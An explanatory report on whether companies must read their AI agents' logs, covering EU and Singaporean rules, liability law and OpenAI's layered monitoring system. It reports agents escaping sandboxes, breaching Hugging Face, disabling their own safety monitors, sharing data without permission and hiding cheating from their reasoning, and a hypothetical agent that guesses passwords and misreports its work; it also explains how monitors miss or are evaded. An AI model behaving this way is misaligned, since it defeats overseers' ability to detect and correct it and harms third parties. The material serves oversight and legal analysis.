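Reading every entry would also be a poor way to find some of the faults that matter most. Suppose the agent ranks 1,000 men and 1,000 women a month and makes 40 log entries for each. At 30 seconds an entry, reading the log would take 667 hours a month, or about four full-time jobs. If the agent shortlists 300 of the men and 200 of the women, each rejection may look reasonable to someone reading it alone. A random sample of 100 applicants would include about 15 shortlisted men and 10 shortlisted women,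 a gap that could easily arise by chance. Comparing the totals for all 2,000 applicants would take a few minutes and show a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The July 2026 amendment lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this kind of comparison when strictly necessary, but it does not require them to make the comparison.

The provider's instructions could settle the matter for a particular system. If they require the supermarket to have a trained person examine 50 rankings a week, it must. Providers therefore have a reason to write demanding instructions, which shift the blame when something goes wrong, but easier ones attract customers.

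Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend the system, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Like a bank's "reason to suspect", this phrase could cover facts that the supermarket would have learned by reading its log. A deployer must report a serious incident only once it has "identified" one, which is closer to requiring actual knowledge. A deployer that doesn't read its logs will identify fewer incidents, although a regulator could treat its ignorance as evidence of poor monitoring.

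EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of many financial firms. By complying with those governance rules, these firms also satisfy the AI Act's duty to monitor.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the rules for AI systems apply to them, though the Commission describes its thinking as preliminary. An agent can be high-risk because certain EU laws require an outside safety assessment of the agent itself, as a product, or of a product it helps to keep safe. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing.

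The first two rows below follow the Commission's draft examples for employment, as Nance and Evans summarise them in *Is My Use Case a High-Risk AI System?* The other rows apply the Act's categories to agents like those in earlier cases.

| Agent's task | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank job applicants | High-risk | Annex III covers recruitment |
| Schedule interviews | Not high-risk | The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks |
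| Score people applying for loans | High-risk | Annex III covers credit scoring |
| Pay supplier invoices | Not high-risk | Annex III does not cover it |
| Summarise patient records | Depends | It may be a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Drive a car | High-risk, but largely outside these articles | The EU regulates it mainly through vehicle law |

The invoice agent is outside the high-risk category whether it loses £8,200 or £8 million, because classification depends on a system's intended purpose. Annex III doesn't cover hacking tests like OpenAI's either, but providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to manage risks, including those from autonomous use.

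Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's classification, and linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. The supermarket therefore could not avoid the high-risk classification by having one agent extract facts from CVs and another turn them into a ranking.

The guidelines may also cover more agents than the Commission intends. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A literal reading could make the invoice company the deployer of a high-risk system, and require it to keep logs for six months, because it bought a general office agent to pay its bills. The draft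 is not binding, and the final version could limit this effect.

A deployer can also become a provider, which Nance and Evans warn may happen when a company creates its own recruitment agent. If the supermarket set up a general office agent to rank applicants, it might have to design the logging and write the instructions that it would then have to follow. The agent's original maker would have to help, unless it had clearly specified that the agent must not be turned into a high-risk system.

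### When the duties begin

The EU originally planned to apply the high-risk duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The EU adopted the delay in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July. The duties now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

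The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. But it gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where product safety laws already provide equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply in full. The Commission could use this power to limit a medical device maker's logging duties, but not a hospital's duties under Article 26.

Systems already in use when the rules begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the supermarket starts using its agent in November 2027 and the agent's design never changes significantly, the high-risk duties may never apply to it. An agent is less likely than most software to stay exempt, because providers often replace the underlying model. The supermarket's duty to keep logs could therefore depend on whether a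 new model counts as a significant change in design.

The Commission must now publish guidelines on Article 26 as well as on the provider's duties. These could settle how much log review a deployer must do, but the amendment sets no deadline. The May 2026 drafts deal only with classification. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final versions by the end of 2026.

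### An unread log under the Product Liability Directive

Another EU law could make unread logs matter in court sooner. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness.

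Suppose someone buys an agent to tidy their files at home, and it deletes their family photographs. The maker's logs show that the same fault has been deleting other customers' files for three months, but nobody at the company has read the logs. The maker cannot defend itself by arguing that it had no duty to read them, because its liability doesn't depend on what it knew. The logs are relevant as evidence that the agent was defective.

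The customer would first have to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a court could then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker failed to disclose it, the court would presume that the agent was defective unless the maker proved otherwise, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*. The first person to read the log might therefore be an expert working for the customer.

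A court will also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, a claimant might argue that a high-risk agent without proper logging breaks such a requirement. The maker would reply that the missing log did not itself cause the damage. A deployer's failure to monitor under Article 26 would be weaker evidence of a defect, because it concerns how someone used the product, not how the maker built it.

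The AI Act generally requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months, while a claimant under the directive has three years to sue after learning of the damage and its cause, and usually up to ten years overall. A maker could therefore lawfully delete a log long before a claim arrived. It is unclear whether a court would treat the deletion as a failure to disclose. Matheson advises companies to review how long they keep key evidence. A company that expects a claim would be unwise to delete anything.

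The directive would not help the invoice company, because only natural persons can claim. It would not usually help a rejected job applicant either, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data but not a missed job. It also applies mainly to makers and sellers, so someone suing the supermarket for not reading a log would normally rely on national law. According to Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, the Commission had proposed a separate directive on fault-based AI claims but withdrew it in 2025.

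Each member state must write the Product Liability Directive into its own law, and some may be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. As of 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft.

### Whether the Act demands the impossible

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, Htin argues in five steps that laws like the AI Act set overseers up to fail.

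1. The law requires a person to oversee a high-risk system and intervene when it fails.
2. People trust automated systems too much, and their attention fades when they only have to watch.
3. Because failures are rare, the overseer is likely to be least alert when one happens.
4. People therefore cannot perform the required task reliably.
5. Requiring it makes a breach inevitable, so merely operating the system becomes a "constructive breach of duty".

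Htin supports the claim about trust with a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe one. Htin's examples of fading attention include the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. Htin also cites the Uber crash, although Vasquez's attention did not simply fade with time.

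A breach of the AI Act is not inevitable, despite the strong evidence about human attention. Article 26 requires the supermarket to appoint competent people, support them and monitor the agent as instructed, but it does not require those people to catch every fault. If an overseer misses one bad ranking after a proper review, the supermarket has not necessarily broken the law. FINRA's Rule 3110 works similarly.

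If nobody could effectively oversee an agent, its provider would be in breach of Article 14 and could not lawfully sell it for a high-risk use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly argues that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The oversight requirement could keep useful products off the market, but companies could comply by restricting an agent until people can oversee it. The supermarket's agent could rank applicants without the power to reject them, or hold its rejections until someone had compared the month's results for men and women.

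Htin also considers negligence law, using a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

B < P × L

Htin argues that B "effectively approaches infinity" when a person has to verify something that only the machine can perceive, such as a pattern in a scan that people cannot see. That may be true of some diagnostic tools, but most log review involves choosing between precautions whose costs differ widely. Suppose the supermarket faces a 10% chance each year of a fault that would cost €500,000, an expected loss of €50,000. Reading the whole log would take 8,000 hours a year and cost €240,000 at €30 an hour, so the formula would not require it. If a monthly comparison of shortlisting rates cost €2,000 a year and halved the risk,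 it would reduce the expected loss by €25,000, and leaving it out would be negligent.

The objection is stronger against the way authorities might enforce the Act. Article 26 does not specify how many agents one person can oversee, and after an accident a regulator could easily decide that the overseer should have noticed. A supermarket could also appoint one well-trained person to watch 500 agents and claim to have complied. "The necessary support" ought to include enough time, and the Commission could say so in its guidelines.

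Htin would keep human oversight. Under the article's proposals, deployers would design the work around human limits and train staff for failures, developers would prove their systems are robust, and both would monitor systems in use and report failures. Much of this is already in the AI Act, so the disagreement is partly about how strictly to read the Act.

### Singapore's framework for agents

On 22 January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is "impractical at scale". It recommends that organisations limit agents' access to tools and systems, require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, monitor agents continuously after deployment, and regularly audit whether the human oversight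 still works.

The framework covers any organisation in Singapore that deploys agents, so it would apply to an invoice agent there. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. The last column applies them to the forged Harlow invoice.

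| Level | What the person does | The £8,200 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every step | The manager could stop the register change or the payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as changing a database or paying someone | The manager could still stop either one |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount | It goes through if the amount is £10,000 |
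| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the actions later | The money has gone before anyone looks |

The first two levels would help only if the manager read the requests. IMDA addressed this problem in an updated version in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The update made logging and monitoring one of an agent's core components and suggested that organisations track how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond to it. Response times would reveal habits like that of the developer who spent a second on each request.

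## AI systems that read the logs first

Singapore's framework acknowledges that people cannot watch everything agents do. The companies that build the most capable agents have concluded the same about their own agents, and they increasingly use AI models to read the logs and alert people.

Chris Painter told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Painter is president of METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after the July breach. According to Krishnan (2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*), he warned that agents often work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other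 AI systems. He also urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

### About 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of sessions

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. The monitor, an AI model that read the agents' reasoning and tool calls, sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. If there were 20 million sessions, that would be one alert per 20,000 sessions.

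People could not have read the rest. In an experiment in Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, human reviewers spent an average of 103 minutes on the record of a single agent's task. At that pace, 20 million sessions would take about 34 million hours, or 43,000 people working full time for the five months. Many coding sessions are much shorter than those tasks, but even at two minutes per session, OpenAI would have needed more than 800 full-time reviewers.

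OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently, along with others they had not reported. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because employees report what they happen to notice. If they had reported ten cases, for example, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of catching all ten.

The bigger weakness was that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on coding, so even a good monitor made no difference to the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach.

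### How the October system chooses what people see

On 29 October OpenAI described a much larger system that monitors all internal use of the company's coding agent, Codex. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it also monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The system has several stages, with later stages using more computing power on fewer records.

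Screening begins with activation probes, small classifiers that flag worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI designed the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of unflagged activity, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

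Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, which NDTV Profit attributes to the probes' sensitivity. All of this activity goes straight to the next stage, so it gets closer scrutiny.

There, an AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls to check for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For workloads that skip the probes, the model runs this check at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

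If the reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent looks into it. The investigator can read earlier transcripts from the agent under review, find out what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI has separate investigators for security problems that may need someone to intervene and for behaviour that researchers may want to study.

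For sensitive workloads, including evaluations, a further stage compares the transcripts with network logs, other system records and information about earlier incidents. This stage might have helped the responders on 27 June, who apparently did not know about the sighting in May. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. If a workload skips this stage, the investigator can alert someone directly.

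The random 5% lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss. If the reviewing model finds ten bad sessions in the sample, the probes have probably missed about 200 in total. But the sample is read by another model, not by people as at a securities firm, so the estimate would leave out any misbehaviour that neither the probes nor the reviewing model can recognise.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

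People must still respond to the alerts, and in August OpenAI set out what it expects of them. Its goal was to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for breaching a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the staff paged can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

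This reverses the on-call staff's approach on 27 June, when they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, doubt is enough to require a pause. On 19 July responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. The rule would have required them to clear the alert or pause the runs within half an hour of receiving it.

By October, where OpenAI had turned paging on, high-priority security alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert. Based on the published times, an agent that misbehaved just after a check could continue for up to about 75 minutes before anyone had to pause it.

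30 minutes until the next check + 15 minutes to reach a person + 30 minutes to decide = 75 minutes

This leaves out the time the investigating agent needs, and a responder may act much sooner. Some critical alerts can also pause a workload automatically. But the invoice agent paid the forged invoice nine seconds after noticing the mismatch, so such a system can limit a long attack and still fail to stop a single bad payment.

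The rule also depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI wrote in August that it was working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responded quickly. That would be sensible, because the company's three most important alerts of the summer all came at weekends.

A false alarm that pauses a large training run wastes expensive computing time, and the research team helping to decide may want its run to continue. Requiring a conclusive answer makes it harder to dismiss an alert with a guess. But if nearly every alert is false, responders may start reaching conclusions in a minute, as Citigroup's traders clicked through their warnings. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside the research team re-examine a sample of cleared alerts.

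An internal rule like this makes review part of particular people's jobs. It may also matter outside the company, because OpenAI has published a 30-minute standard and would find it hard to argue after another breach that five hours of deliberation was reasonable.

### The replay of July and the escape in September

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. By this measure, the company would have had plenty of time to intervene.

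The replay is good evidence that the July logs contained enough to justify an alert. It is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved them after studying this one. A replay also cannot test the responders, whose judgement was the weak point on 27 June.

A better test came from a real escape in September, when a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could therefore investigate during the run. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

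The 18-minute response was much faster than OpenAI's response in July. Nobody had to replay anything, and the responders did not know in advance what they would find. But this is one success, and nobody could report an escape that the monitors missed. Beginning a review also does not by itself stop the model, which could have done a lot in 18 minutes if it had been trying to attack someone.

### Twenty thousand false alarms

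Even a very accurate monitor produces many false alarms when it reads enough logs. If it read 20 million sessions, nearly all of them harmless, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take a person about 3,300 hours.

20,000,000 × 0.001 = 20,000 false alerts

20,000 × 10 minutes = 200,000 minutes, or about 3,300 hours

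That is full-time work for about four people over five months. OpenAI could easily afford them, but they would spend nearly all their time reading about harmless behaviour. If 200 of the 20 million sessions contained something serious and the monitor caught 90% of those 200, the reviewers would find 180 real cases among 20,180 alerts, or about one in 112.

The company could reduce the false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, or it could have an investigating agent check each alert before a person sees it. The table compares these options using invented error rates.

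| Arrangement | False alerts people see | Serious cases people see, out of 200 | Serious cases missed | Time to review all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive monitor, flags 1% of harmless sessions | 200,000 | 198 | 2 | 33,400 hours |
| Moderate monitor, flags 0.1% | 20,000 | 180 | 20 | 3,400 hours |
| Strict monitor, flags 0.005% | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 180 hours |
| Moderate monitor, then an investigator that clears 95% of false alerts and 5% of real ones | 1,000 | 171 | 29 | 200 hours |

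The strict monitor and the investigator leave people with almost the same amount of work, but the strict monitor misses more than three times as many serious cases. This difference is the main argument for having several stages. An investigator can gather more evidence about a doubtful session that a stricter threshold would discard.

OpenAI's total of about 1,000 alerts in March is similar to the last two rows, but readers cannot tell from the total alone which row is closer to the truth. A company could report the same figure if it set its threshold to match the number of people available to read alerts, as U.S. Bank did.

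### Whether a machine can perform the duty

Most of the rules in the earlier cases allow software to read the records. FINRA accepts this for securities firms, and the US Security Rule does not require a person to look at each entry in a hospital's log. But the European AI Act requires two people to verify a remote biometric match, and an AI model could not replace either of them.

Where a rule does not require humans to read the logs, a company should be able to use an automated monitor if it has good reason to believe that the monitor works. The company or the supervisor still holds the duty and is answerable for anything the monitor misses, because nobody can sue or fine an AI model.

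The case for allowing this is stronger if AI models read logs better than people do. Scale AI tested this in 2025 with agents that had an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. Reviewers rated how suspicious each record was. The researchers scored accuracy as the chance that a reviewer would rate a randomly chosen case of sabotage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. People scored 0.65, despite spending 103 minutes on each record. The best AI monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87.

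That monitor was still impractical. To catch most of the sabotage, it would have wrongly flagged more than one in five harmless records, or over four million of the 20 million sessions in the example. Much more capable models have since replaced it, but the agents they monitor have improved too. The experiment tested general reviewers on unfamiliar tasks. A finance manager reading about her own suppliers might do better than 0.65, because she would know that Harlow Packaging has not changed banks in ten years.

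A claimant would do better to argue that the company relied on its monitor without finding out what the monitor missed than to argue that a careful company would have had people read every log. Having people read every log would be slower, far more expensive and possibly less effective.

### What people still have to check

Somebody has to know which activity the monitor reads. OpenAI said in March that its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, outside testers found gaps in the wider system as it stood on 21 July. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models qualified for monitoring. The two figures don't conflict, because they measure different kinds of traffic, but a reader needs to know what the company counted to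 interpret either one.

Coverage has grown since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company monitors its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools. Someone will have to maintain that coverage as employees connect agents to new systems. Software could do a simple check by comparing the list of running agents with the list of logs the monitor received that day, without reading the logs themselves.

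Finding the cases that the monitor missed is harder. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would help reviewers find common faults but not rare ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 of those sessions contained something serious, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of them and find nothing serious. At ten minutes each, this would take 50,000 hours.

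Planting known cases takes much less work. If testers add 100 records of bad behaviour to the logs and the monitor flags 90, its true catch rate for cases like these is probably between about 83% and 94%. OpenAI also uses auditing agents that vary tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour, partly to test whether its safeguards would detect it. These methods reveal little about behaviour that neither the testers nor their agents have imagined. In April 2026, for example, few people would have thought of planting a case in which agents left one another notes on a software server.

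Someone also has to look at the totals, because a reviewer who reads one alert at a time can miss a change across many. After the July incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning its agents had written during one of the training runs that produced the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly the same throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI now tracks its monitors' flags throughout training and uses them to help decide whether to change or pause a run.

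The monitor's accuracy also depends on what the agent writes. In Scale AI's experiment, detection was nearly perfect when the monitor could read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Companies therefore have to be careful about how they use the misconduct they find, because a model that gets lower rewards whenever its reasoning reveals cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI has seen agents do this.

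OpenAI's response is to leave the reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, and to keep the sample in training. Outsiders could see this as finding misconduct and ignoring it. A supervisor would be expected to discipline a broker caught misleading customers, but penalising a model could make its recorded reasoning less candid. The correction may have to come from somewhere else, such as fixing the task that rewarded cheating. The company should record why it left the reward unchanged and kept the sample, because the log will be evidence that it knew about the behaviour.

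### A monitor built by the company it watches

The monitor may also be too similar to the agent. In March, OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models. If an agent built on the same model did something wrong, the monitor might share the misunderstanding that caused it or, in the worst case, help conceal it. However, a weaker monitor may not understand what a capable agent is doing. OpenAI has also run several monitors, including older models, over the same records.

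A second monitor helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of serious cases and their errors are unrelated, 1% will get past both, but if they miss the same cases, 10% will. Of the 200 serious sessions in the earlier example, that would be 2 missed sessions or 20. A company can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same planted cases and counting how many both miss.

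The agents must also be unable to interfere with the monitor. OpenAI disclosed that its agents weakened its misalignment monitoring while making software changes in two cases in early October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. A monitor that has stopped working produces no alerts, as with Citigroup's disabled check in 2021. OpenAI said in August that it was adding automated tests to check regularly whether its controls were working. A harmless test event every hour would do this, provided that a person was told whenever the expected alert did not arrive.

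It also matters that the people who test a monitor are independent of it. At U.S. Bank, the employee who managed the alert software wrote its supposedly independent review. An AI laboratory could avoid this by assigning the testing to people who neither built the monitor nor run the experiments it might interrupt, and by letting outsiders test it too. The outsiders who tested OpenAI's system had access to internal code, documents and some staff. But The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the testers had not verified this.

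### What other laboratories report

Like OpenAI, Anthropic monitors its own agents and has let outsiders examine how it does so. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a broader exercise in early 2026, in which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments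 highly resistant to being found and shut down, but it expected this to become substantially easier within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

METR wants regular outside assessments of this kind throughout the industry. It acknowledges that in the first one, a company could withdraw without anyone outside knowing and could redact information about itself. METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back on their redactions. A bank cannot choose whether its examiner publishes a finding, so this arrangement is much weaker than the one that caught U.S. Bank, though it is better than each laboratory assessing itself.

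### When the agent belongs to a customer

When a company buys an agent, the maker's staff may not be reviewing what the agent does. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for some external deployments of its most capable models, with allowances for customers' privacy. According to NDTV Profit, this version does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the monitor can pause a conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams, but they have to set this up.

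OpenAI also recommends a Codex setting called auto-review, in which another model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the agent carries it out. The model then blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested from the July incident. Auto-review is a form of approval, so it can prevent harm that an alert would only report, although users can still confirm an action without reading the request.

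If the invoice company had bought its agent on similar terms, a monitor might well have flagged the decision to change Harlow Packaging's bank details and pay at once. If the company had arranged for alerts to go to the engineer who maintains the server, he would have needed instructions to pass this one to the finance manager, and she would have needed to know that she could stop the payment or call the bank. If the company had never chosen a recipient, nobody would have heard about the fraud, even if the monitor had identified it correctly.

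## Liability that depends on what a company knew

Under some laws, a company has a defence if it did not know about its agent's misconduct. On 1 October 2026 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced a bill that would make companies liable for hacking by AI agents, depending partly on what the companies knew. Rules like this can give a company a reason not to read its logs, because reading them is one of the main ways it finds out what its agents have done.

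### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, with human intruders in mind. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable".

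The senators' bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, has separate tests for companies that run agents and companies that build them. MeriTalk reports that an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Developers could face both criminal and civil liability, and federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to "develop responsibly or face prison time". The existing Act allows up to five years in prison for a first offence of recklessly causing serious damage through intentional unauthorised access.

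The operator's test is hard to interpret. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, but the law does not recognise a program as having a state of mind. "Knowingly" could mean only that the company knew it was running the agent, which it nearly always does, or that it knew the agent was dangerous. Hawley's own outline, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is clearer. It would make users liable for deploying agents recklessly, and criminally liable if they knowingly deployed an agent and allowed it to commit crimes.

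The legal test for developers concerns what they knew an agent could do, so a large laboratory could not avoid this knowledge by leaving its logs unread. OpenAI ran its hacking tests to measure this ability. In court, it would have to argue that its safeguards were reasonable, and evidence that people or monitors had read the logs would help. A small developer that adapts someone else's model for bookkeeping might never test whether it can hack, so it could first learn of the ability from a log of a break-in. But Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company whose agents committed such a break-in could say it had not known they might.

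The bill is not law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's article of 9 November, still discusses what would happen if it passed. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that AI legislation will be hard to pass because President Trump objects to anything that could hinder the industry.

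### One unread log under four rules

Suppose an American wholesaler uses an agent to collect delivery dates from its suppliers' websites. On Monday one site rejects the agent's login. The agent guesses an administrator's password, gets in and accidentally deletes a batch of orders, which costs the supplier $40,000. The log records every step, but the agent reports only that it has collected the dates. On Thursday it does the same to a second supplier, which loses $60,000. Anyone who read Monday's entries would have understood them and could have had the agent switched off by Wednesday.

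The table shows what the wholesaler would owe its suppliers, assuming that it was not careless to deploy the agent in the first place.

| Rule | Nobody reads the log | Someone reads it on Tuesday and stops the agent | Someone reads it on Tuesday and does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Reason to know | $0, or $60,000 if the first supplier complained on Tuesday | $0 | $60,000 |
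| Negligence | $60,000 if a careful company would have read the log by Wednesday | $0 | $60,000 |
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

If the wholesaler is liable only for what it actually knew, reading the log cannot reduce what it owes. An employee who reads the log and stops the agent saves the second supplier $60,000, but the wholesaler would have owed nothing anyway and has paid for the review. If the employee reads the entry and forgets to tell anyone, the wholesaler owes $60,000. A lawyer who considered only this rule would advise against reading the log. American technology companies have had a similar incentive under patent law, where courts can triple the damages for deliberate infringement, and many told their engineers not to read other companies' patents.

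Under a reason-to-know rule, a warning gives the company a legal reason to read the log. If the first supplier complains on Tuesday, a court will probably treat the wholesaler as knowing what a quick look at the log would have revealed, as the New Jersey court did with XYC. Without a warning, access to the log may not be enough, as the Chicago police officers found. An alert from an automated monitor could count as a warning. If the software flagged Monday's break-in and nobody opened the alert, the wholesaler would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know. A company that buys a monitor but assigns nobody to read its alerts could therefore be worse off in court than if it had no monitor.

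Negligence law gives a company a reason to read its agent's logs when the review is worth its cost. Suppose a weekly review costs $500 and the agent causes a pair of break-ins like these once a year.

52 × $500 = $26,000 a year to prevent a $60,000 loss

Under the Learned Hand formula, the wholesaler would be negligent if it skipped the review. If it reviewed the log carefully but still missed the entry, it would have a good defence. If the review cost $1,500 a week, or $78,000 a year, it would be reasonable not to read the log.

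Under strict liability, reading the log is no defence to the first supplier's claim, but it prevents the second supplier's claim, so the $26,000 review leaves the company $34,000 better off. Under the actual-knowledge rule, the same review would leave the company $26,000 worse off, although the second supplier would benefit just as much.

These figures cover only what the wholesaler owes other people. It would probably also lose the suppliers' goodwill, and an agent that guesses passwords may later damage its own company. Few companies would therefore want to know nothing about their agents, whatever the law. The legal incentive matters most when an agent harms strangers.

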